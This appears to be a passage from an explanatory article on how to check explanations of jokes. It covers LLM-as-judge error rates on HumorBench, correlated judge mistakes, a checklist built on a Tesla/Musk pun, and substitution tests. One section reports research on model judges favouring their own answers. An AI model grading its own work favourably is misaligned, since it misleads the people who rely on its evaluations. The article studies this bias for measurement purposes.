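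Qwen's scores correlated less closely with the main human rater's than the two students' scores did. The students' correlations with the rater were 0.765 for accuracy and 0.795 for completeness. The square of a correlation is the share of variation that two sets of scores have in common, and for accuracy this was 41% for Qwen and 59% for the students. On Krippendorff's alpha, Qwen did almost as well as the students (0.565 against 0.574 for accuracy). Unlike correlation, alpha also falls when raters differ in strictness, so one possible reason is that Qwen was about as strict as the main rater but worse than the students at telling which explanations were better. The students scored only a sample of the explanations, so the comparison is rough.

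*Unreliable Narrator Framing as a Cost-effective Mechanism for Satire Explanation* (2026) compared a model judge with three people on explanations of satirical news. They all scored the same 50 explanations by Llama 3.1 8B on six scales. The judge gave lower scores than the people on every scale, but its scores correlated significantly with theirs on five (from 0.44 to 0.76). The sixth scale rated the account of what the article says on the surface, and the three people didn't agree with one another on it, so no judge could have matched them.

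There seems to be no published comparison between people and one of the leading models of late 2026 as a judge of joke explanations.

### Is the HumorBench grader too lenient?

To check GPT-4o as a grader, Narad and colleagues collected 300 expert verdicts on explanations by three models. GPT-4o wrongly passed 14.8% of the elements that were missing from the explanations and wrongly failed 6.5% of those that were stated. Because the first rate is higher, they call the grader lenient and advise readers to treat HumorBench scores as upper bounds.

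That advice doesn't account for how many explanations contained the element and how many didn't. The published rates imply that the experts found it in about 245 of the 300 cases. GPT-4o wrongly failed about 16 of these and wrongly passed about 8 of the other 55. It passed about 8 fewer explanations than the experts did, so it was slightly too strict overall on this sample.

Because of the same imbalance, a grader that passed everything would have been right about 82% of the time, so 92% is less impressive than it looks. Corrected for chance, GPT-4o's agreement with the experts is a kappa of about 0.75, compared with 0.87 among Xu and colleagues' human annotators on a similar task.

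We can use the two error rates to correct a HumorBench score. If *t* is the true share of elements that a model states, the grader's observed pass rate *q* should be

*q* = *t*(1 − FNR) + (1 − *t*)FPR

The first term counts stated elements that the grader passes, and the second counts missing elements that it passes by mistake. Solving for *t* gives

*t* = (*q* − FPR) / (1 − FPR − FNR)

For o3's score on the full test, this is (0.875 − 0.148) / 0.787, or about 0.92.

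| Model and set of elements | HumorBench score | Corrected score |
|---|---|---|
| o3, all 499 | 87.5% | 92% |
| DeepSeek-V3, all 499 | 72.2% | 73% |
| o3, the 100 hardest | 59.85% | 57% |
| o3-mini, the 100 hardest | 32.93% | 23% |

The grader's wrong passes and wrong fails cancel out when *t* equals FPR / (FPR + FNR), about 69%. Below 69%, the grader passes too many elements and the score is an upper bound, as Narad and colleagues say. Above 69%, the score is too low, because so many elements are stated that wrong fails outnumber wrong passes even at a low error rate. o3, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Gemini 2.5 Pro and both DeepSeek models all scored above 69% on the full test.

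Rogan and Gladen published the formula in 1978 to correct for imperfect diagnostic tests. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, recommend it for model judges, along with a confidence interval that accounts for the limited number of human verdicts. Applied to HumorBench, their method gives o3 an interval of about 87% to 98% on all the elements and 42% to 69% on the hardest. Each interval includes the uncorrected score, so 300 human verdicts aren't enough to be sure whether either score is too high or too low.

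### Do the error rates carry over?

The correction assumes that GPT-4o makes mistakes at the same rate whichever model it grades. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) shows that a judge's error rates can differ between models. In one test, Gemma 4 31B judged two other models' answers to biology questions. Fiedler measured the judge's quality as 1 minus its false positive rate and its false negative rate, so a perfect judge scores 1 and a useless one scores 0. Gemma scored 0.18 on one model's answers and 0.53 on the other's. Using one model's error rates to correct both models' scores in biology could produce a confident estimate that ranks the worse model above the better one.

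HumorBench's grader does much better on this measure, at 0.79, but its error rates also vary between models. It wrongly passed 10% of the elements missing from Gemini 2.5 Pro's explanations and almost 20% of those missing from Claude 3.7 Sonnet's. That is enough to change their order on the hardest elements:

| | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|
| HumorBench score | 54% | 52% |
| Corrected with the average error rates | 50% | 48% |
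| Corrected with each model's own error rates | 48% | 51% |

I wouldn't conclude from a two-point difference on this subset that Gemini is better. The sample contains only about 20 elements that Gemini missed and 10 that Claude missed, so changing one or two verdicts could reverse the order again.

GPT-4o's error rates may also differ between elements. Its verdicts determined which 100 elements counted as the hardest, so an element that it often fails by mistake is more likely to be in this group. If GPT-4o wrongly failed 20% of the elements in this group that explanations did state, instead of 6.5%, o3's corrected score would be 69%, compared with the reported 59.85%.

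Model judges' mistakes can be concentrated in a few items. *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges* (2026) describes a judge that used a checklist with 130 question-specific lines, five of which accounted for 25 of its 85 errors. The judge was lenient, since it accepted 10.4% of missing elements and rejected only 0.1% of those present.

Narad and colleagues' check for inconsistent verdicts wouldn't have caught an element that GPT-4o got wrong every time.

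### Correct elements beside invented ones

As a grader, GPT-4o received the description of the cartoon, the caption, the explanation and one required element, and had to decide only whether the explanation "explicitly covers" that element. Its instructions were to accept paraphrases, ignore extra details, and fail an explanation that omitted or contradicted the element.

An explanation of the weasel cartoon could state both required elements and then add that the politician is a senator nicknamed the Weasel. The senator is invented, but he doesn't contradict either element, so the explanation should get credit for both.

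This isn't counted as a mistake in the 92% figure, because the grader was asked only whether the element was there. A more accurate grader following the same instructions would also pass the explanation. To catch the error about the senator, a grader would have to be asked separately whether everything else in the explanation is true, and a list of required elements doesn't help answer that.

### Missing the same jokes

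A judge that misunderstands a joke may accept an explanation with the same mistake. For example, if a model and its judge both miss the hole in the roof of the New Yorker barbershop, the judge has no basis for rejecting the explanation that the customer is merely dissatisfied.

Models tend to make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models' answers to multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they picked the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with the 33% expected by chance. More accurate models shared more of their mistakes, even when they came from different companies. When the researchers used one model's answers to mark the others, that model gave weaker models too much credit and stronger models too little. It accepted wrong answers that matched its own and rejected right ones it had missed.

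GPT-4o might have had trouble grading o3's explanations. When GPT-4o took HumorBench itself, its explanations included only 42.68% of the hardest elements, compared with 59.85% for o3's. Giving GPT-4o each required element should help a lot, because it no longer has to work out the joke before judging an explanation. But it still has to recognise the element when it's paraphrased, which may be harder if it can't work out why the element matters.

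*User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* (2026) provides some indirect evidence, from requests that weren't about jokes. Model judges compared answers written with and without a user's feedback. They correctly preferred the answer with feedback 87.7% of the time on requests where they could improve an answer by themselves, but only 72.2% of the time where they needed the feedback to improve it.

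Using several judges helps less than one might expect, because their mistakes are correlated. If the average correlation between the mistakes of *k* judges is ρ, the judges are equivalent to about *k* / (1 + (*k* − 1)ρ) independent ones. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) found a correlation of 0.206 among ten judges, making them equivalent to about 3.5 independent judges. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) found a correlation of 0.391, making its nine judges equivalent to only about two. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, compared with fewer than one expected if their mistakes had been independent. *Comparing Apples to Oranges* also tried a panel, but Qwen alone agreed better with the human rater.

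A model judge may also accept whatever the question assumes. *Puns Lost in Translation* (2026), a study of English and French puns, cites earlier evidence that model judges can do this when they interpret humour. If the question calls a line a joke, the judge might therefore approve an explanation even when the line contains no joke.

### Favouring their own work

Model judges can favour their own text, even when they only mark elements as present or absent. Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026), in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, tested this with requirements that a computer program can check, such as using no commas or writing code that passes a test. They measured how often a judge marked a failed requirement as met, then divided its rate for its own answers by its rate for answers from unrelated models, so a ratio of 1 means no favouritism.

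On code, eight of the twelve judges had a ratio clearly above 1. GPT-5's was about 20, but it was also the most accurate judge, with 97% of its verdicts correct, so the ratio describes fairly rare mistakes. On instructions like "no commas", the bias was clear for only two judges. Results for medical answers were mixed, and four judges were harsher on their own answers than on others'. Pombal and colleagues found that self-preference was much stronger when a judge had to choose between two answers, as in a preference test. A majority vote among five judges reduced the bias but did not remove it.

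The same ratio is 1.0 for HumorBench, where GPT-4o graded some of its own explanations. It wrongly passed 14.8% of the elements missing from them, and the average for Claude and Gemini was also 14.8%. This fits Narad and colleagues' conclusion that GPT-4o had no significant advantage. But GPT-4o's 14.8% for its own explanations is 4 mistakes on 27 missing elements, and a sample that small could easily hide a moderate bias.

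Hiding which model wrote each answer may do little to stop judges from favoring their own. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), a study of medical answers, every judge ranked its own answer higher than outside judges did. Telling the judges which model had written each answer slightly reduced this bias.

Some earlier reports of self-preference may be exaggerated. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) points out that a strong model can prefer its own answers to a weak model's simply because they are better. In Xu and colleagues' pun test, GPT-4 judged explanations by the closely related GPT-4-Turbo, which did very well. The element check by human annotators confirms that those explanations were good, so GPT-4's approval isn't evidence of favouritism, though favouritism is still possible.

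Models may also be biased towards other models when they judge humour. *Assessing the Capabilities of LLMs in Humor* (2025) used *oogiri*, a Japanese game in which players give funny answers to a prompt. Model judges rated models' answers about as highly as the best human ones, while people rated them below the middling human ones. The model judges also gave high scores to answers that had nothing to do with the prompt. They were rating the quality of the answers, including how funny they were, and a model that rates jokes differently from people might still recognise a correct explanation.

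There is less evidence on whether length and style affect a judge's ratings. The study of recommender systems found a link between length and ratings, but it isn't conclusive. Nobody seems to have tested this directly for explanations of jokes by giving a judge the same content at two lengths or in two layouts.

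## How should an explanation be checked in practice?

Anyone who gets a joke can check an explanation of it in six steps:

1. Before reading any explanation, write down the required elements. A rater who reads a polished explanation first may adopt its idea of what matters.
2. Mark each element as stated, missing or contradicted. A missing fact leaves readers where they were, while a contradicted one misleads them.
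3. List every other claim in the explanation and check it. The list of elements can't catch inventions, because it contains only what should be there.
4. Score accuracy and completeness separately. A single score hides whether the explanation says too little or says something false.
5. Ask whether the explanation would fit a different joke equally well. If it would, it is probably empty.
6. If the explanation credits the joke to a particular word, replace that word and see whether the joke still works.

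The first step, listing what an explanation must include, is the hardest. When Narad and colleagues wrote required elements for cartoon captions, they kept each one short, easy to verify and free of opinions about what is funny. Each element covered only one idea, because an explanation might state just half of a longer element. A former chief cartoon editor of the New Yorker reviewed 30 of the elements and found them all fair. An ordinary reader's list will be less reliable, so if an explanation makes a valid point that the list lacks, the rater can add that point and mark all the explanations again.

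### Three explanations of the Tesla joke

One of the topical jokes in *Comparing Apples to Oranges* begins "New Teslas don't come with a new car smell" and ends "They come with an Elon Musk." It has two required elements: Elon Musk runs Tesla, and musk is a scent. Here is a correct explanation, invented like the two after it:

> Elon Musk runs Tesla, and musk is a scent used in perfume. The joke treats his name as the smell of a new Tesla.

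The next one is fluent but attributes the joke to Musk's fame:

> The joke plays on how completely Elon Musk dominates Tesla. Buyers expect the pleasant smell of a new car but get his outsized personality instead.

The last one explains the joke correctly and then makes something up:

> Elon Musk runs Tesla, and musk is a scent used in perfume, so the joke is that new Teslas smell of musk. It refers to 2018, when Tesla began spraying its cars with musk at the factory because buyers had complained about the smell of glue.

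| | Correct | Musk's fame | Invented fact |
|---|---|---|---|
| Musk runs Tesla | Stated | Stated | Stated |
| Musk is a scent | Stated | Missing | Stated |
| Other claims | True | False: his fame is what makes the joke work | False: Tesla sprayed its cars with musk |
| Accuracy (0 to 5) | 5 | 2 | 3 |
| Completeness (0 to 5) | 5 | 2 | 5 |
| Would it fit another joke? | No | Yes, with new names | No |

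The scores follow the rubric from *Comparing Apples to Oranges*, and only the correct explanation passes. Another rater might well give the fame explanation a 1.

The fame explanation would also fit "New Facebook accounts don't come with any friends. They come with a Mark Zuckerberg" if the names were changed. That line has no double meaning, which suggests that the explanation misses what is special about the Tesla joke.

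The claim about the factory needs to be checked with a search, because it's hard to judge by how likely it sounds. Musk did sell a perfume called Burnt Hair in 2022, which may seem just as unlikely.

Both the correct explanation and the one with the invented fact would get full marks in an element check like HumorBench's. In a preference test, a judge who knew that Tesla had never sprayed its cars with musk would choose the correct explanation, while one who didn't might prefer the extra detail. The two methods could also disagree about the fame explanation. It states only one of the two elements, but a judge in a hurry might still pick it over the correct one because it sounds more insightful.

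### Replacing the word

The idea behind the substitution test is about two thousand years old. In *De Oratore*, Cicero separates jokes that depend on the thought, which survive any change of wording, from jokes that depend on the words themselves. One of his examples of wordplay is Cato calling a man named Nobilior "Mobilior", Latin for "more changeable". The joke would disappear with any other word for "changeable".

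Three changes to the Tesla joke show what it depends on:

| Change | Does the joke still work? |
|---|---|
| "an Elon Musk" becomes "their chief executive" | No. He is the same man and just as famous, but the scent has gone. |
| "a new car smell" becomes "a spare tyre" | No. Nothing now suggests that "Musk" is a scent. |
| "Teslas" becomes "Fords" | Barely. The scent is still there, but Musk has nothing to do with Ford. |

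The first change is the most useful because it removes the reference to scent but keeps the fame, so the joke would still work if it depended on Musk's fame. Replacing "an Elon Musk" with "a free umbrella" would also ruin the joke, but it wouldn't show which explanation was right because it would remove both.

The next step is to put the altered line into a new conversation with a neutral question, such as "Is there a joke in this line?" If the model's answer still describes a pun on "musk" when the line says "their chief executive", the answer is probably based on a memorized version of the original.

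Models often fail this part of the test, as PunBreak showed, and asking them to identify the pun word may not help. In *I See What You Did There*, Gemini 3 Pro rejected only 25% of the altered captions based on sound when it had to locate the pun, about the same as when it answered yes or no. That prompt was biased towards the answer "pun", but a prompt biased the other way raised the figure by only four points.

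The substitution test is better at ruling out a wrong explanation than at confirming a right one. If the joke is still funny after the word is replaced, an explanation that relies on that word is wrong. If the joke is no longer funny, the word was necessary, but the explanation may still be wrong about what it contributed. Jokes that depend on the thought, such as O'Riley asking if he can keep the money, may have no single word to replace. A replacement can also be funny in its own right, as a few in PunBreak arguably are.

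The model's response to an altered line is weak evidence about its explanation of the original. A model might explain the Tesla joke correctly and still accept the broken version when a user presents it as a joke. It might also reject the broken version but explain the original incorrectly.

### Four criteria from 2026

Arnett, Nguyen and Jiang (2026), in *Re-defining Humor Data Objects for AI Humor Research*, propose four criteria for explanations of humour:

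- Groundedness: the explanation relies only on the joke and its context, or on common-sense assumptions that it states.
- Completeness: it identifies why the humour works or fails.
- True mechanism: it identifies what really makes the joke work.
- No unsupported facts: it doesn't introduce any.

The correct explanation of the Tesla joke meets all four criteria. The fame explanation fails on completeness and mechanism, but it is arguably grounded and supported, since everybody knows that Musk is famous. The explanation with the invented fact is complete and has the right mechanism, but its story about the factory is neither grounded nor supported.

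The criteria overlap, but each can reveal flaws that the others don't. "It's a pun on 'musk'" names the right mechanism but is incomplete. An explanation that assumed readers know who runs Tesla would contain no unsupported facts, but it wouldn't be fully grounded if it left that assumption unstated.

Arnett and colleagues also tested two prompts with GPT-4o mini on 31 lines from a collection of TED talks and sitcoms. In one talk, the speaker describes a company that occasionally gives its engineers a short time to work on anything they want and calls these occasions "FedEx days". The speaker adds that the name is a trademark violation but "pretty clever". The model's explanation from the first prompt also described the line as clever, but did not mention that FedEx is known for overnight delivery.

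The second prompt told the model not to accept words like "clever", "ironic" or "play on words" unless it also identified the exact trigger, what it refers to and how that creates humour. This is a good rule for human raters too. The prompt also let the model answer that the transcript didn't contain enough information to explain the laughter.

The researchers accepted 17 of the 31 answers with the first prompt and 27 with the second. Most of this gain came from the model recognising when a joke couldn't be explained. Errors from missing context or unseen visuals fell from 12 to 4, while errors from unexplained references fell from 2 to none. The researchers had designed the second prompt after studying the model's mistakes on the same 31 lines, so the prompt would probably do less well on new ones.

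Before checking an explanation, it's worth making sure that the text contains the whole joke. A caption without its cartoon, or a punchline without the slide the speaker was pointing to, may be impossible for anyone to explain correctly from the words alone.

### Does the explanation help someone else?

Another way to judge an explanation is to see whether it helps someone do a task, a property called *simulatability*. The term usually refers to how well people can predict a model's outputs from its explanations, which is how *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) defines it. Sun, Narayan-Chen and colleagues (2022), in *ExPUNations*, used it for jokes. Their task was to decide whether a text is a joke, and they scored explanations by how much they helped:

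simulatability = accuracy with the explanation − accuracy without it

If a model classified 75% of texts correctly on its own and 85% with explanations, for example, the explanations would score 10 percentage points.

*ExPUNations* introduced ExPUN, the dataset that supplied the human explanations in the pun comparisons. Ten full-time annotators at Amazon wrote the explanations, with detailed instructions and regular feedback, although Sun and colleagues describe the work as crowdsourced. Five annotators read each of the 1,999 texts, and those who thought a text was a joke explained it.

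The researchers trained three small language models, including BERT, to classify the texts. Human explanations made the models more accurate, but those written by T5, an older model, didn't. T5 often found the pun word but not the word it sounds like. For "A gossip is someone with a great sense of rumor", it wrote that "rumor" sounds like "rumor" instead of "humor".

A third method, ELV, trained one module to write explanations and another to classify texts using them. This improved accuracy, although many of the explanations weren't fluent English. Sun and colleagues suspect that the improvement came from the training method rather than the explanations' content.

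An explanation can help with a task and still be wrong, because the task may need very little of what it says. Reading "This is a play on words" is enough to classify the Tesla line as a joke, even if the explanation then wrongly says that the pun is on "car". The human explanations may also have given away the answer. Annotators wrote one only after deciding that the text was a joke, so the 168 texts with no explanation were very likely to be non-jokes. The missing explanations can't account for the whole benefit, because most of the non-jokes had at least one explanation from an annotator who disagreed with the majority.

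Poché, Jourdan and colleagues (2026), in *Limitations of Automated Simulatability*, found a clear case of this problem outside humour. They used language models in place of people to predict how another model would classify texts, and replaced the category names with labels such as "Class_1". The highest-scoring "explanation" revealed which category each label stood for but contained no information about how the other model made its decisions.

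When the category names were visible, explanations made little difference for three of the four language models, probably because those models could already classify most of the texts without help. Similarly, a strong model that already understands a joke might gain nothing from a perfect explanation, and the explanation would then score zero.

People can also use an explanation successfully without understanding it. In *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (2026), some participants predicted an AI system's decisions accurately but named the wrong feature when asked what the decisions depended on. Others had fully correct explanations and still couldn't predict the decisions.

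A harder task would make simulatability more informative. *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026) tests whether explanations help predict what a model will do when its input changes. For jokes, researchers could show people an explanation and ask which altered versions would still be funny. Someone who believed the fame explanation would expect "They come with their chief executive" to be funny, while someone with the correct explanation wouldn't. The test would work only with people who hadn't already got the joke, and nobody seems to have tried it.

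### Precautions for researchers

A study that compares explanations by people and models needs some further controls:

- Blind presentation. Raters shouldn't know who wrote an explanation. Removing the name may not be enough, so an editor should also remove stock openings and unusual formatting from both sides.
- Matched length. Giving every writer the same word limit may not achieve this. Researchers can pair explanations by their actual length, or test a long and a short version of each to see whether the verdict changes.
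- Altered jokes. Some of the jokes should be broken ones, with no warning to the people or models explaining them.
- New jokes. Writing new jokes helps only until they are published, so it makes sense to keep some of them private. The organisers of JOKER, one of the pun collections that Zangari and Marcuzzo used, share the full set only on request.
- Raters who know the references. Researchers can ask raters to write down the required elements themselves, and let them skip any joke they don't get.

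Even trained raters will need that last option. In ExPUN, a majority of the five annotators understood 1,795 of the 1,999 texts, leaving about one in ten that most did not understand. They also agreed only moderately on which texts they understood (an average kappa of 0.40), so a rater who understands one joke may not understand the next.

### When the reader doesn't get the joke

Someone who doesn't get a joke can't list its required elements, and can't tell at first whether changing a word has ruined it. They can still check each claim, ask whether the explanation would fit another joke, and insist on knowing which words matter and what each one means.

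To check an explanation of a pun, it helps to say the words aloud and look them up in a dictionary. *PunGraph* (Su, Huang and colleagues, 2026) studied the mistakes of Qwen2.5-7B, a small model from 2024. When the model gave the wrong alternative word for a pun, that word often sounded too different from the one in the text. When it gave the wrong meanings, they tended to match the dictionary less well than its correct answers did.

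The researchers measured how alike two words sound by counting the changes needed to turn one into the other:

similarity = 1 − (number of changes) / (length of the longer word)

Removing one of the five sounds in "splice" gives "slice", so the pair scores 0.8. The formula can't replace listening to the words, though. In British pronunciation, "wyvern" and "wizen" share three of their five sounds and score 0.6, but the annotators for PunBreak saw no similarity between them.

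A reader can use a dictionary to check that "splice" doesn't mean adding toppings to a pizza. A dictionary wouldn't help with GPT-3.5's explanation of "barked", but the reader can look for parts of the joke that the explanation never uses, such as the Brandenburg Concertos. The explanation of the Tesla joke that relies on fame mentions the new car smell, but it would work equally well with any other feature of a new car. It also doesn't account for the odd word "an", which treats Elon Musk as something a car might come with, like a smell.

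Once an explanation seems to make sense, the reader can try the substitution test. For example, a reader who has just learned that musk is a scent can replace "an Elon Musk" with "their chief executive" and see that the connection with the smell disappears.

A wrong explanation can still pass all these checks, as the one about messy eaters would. The best way to catch such an explanation is to search for the unusual combination in the joke, without relying on what the model said. A search for "teenagers eating Tide" should lead straight to the Tide Pod Challenge.
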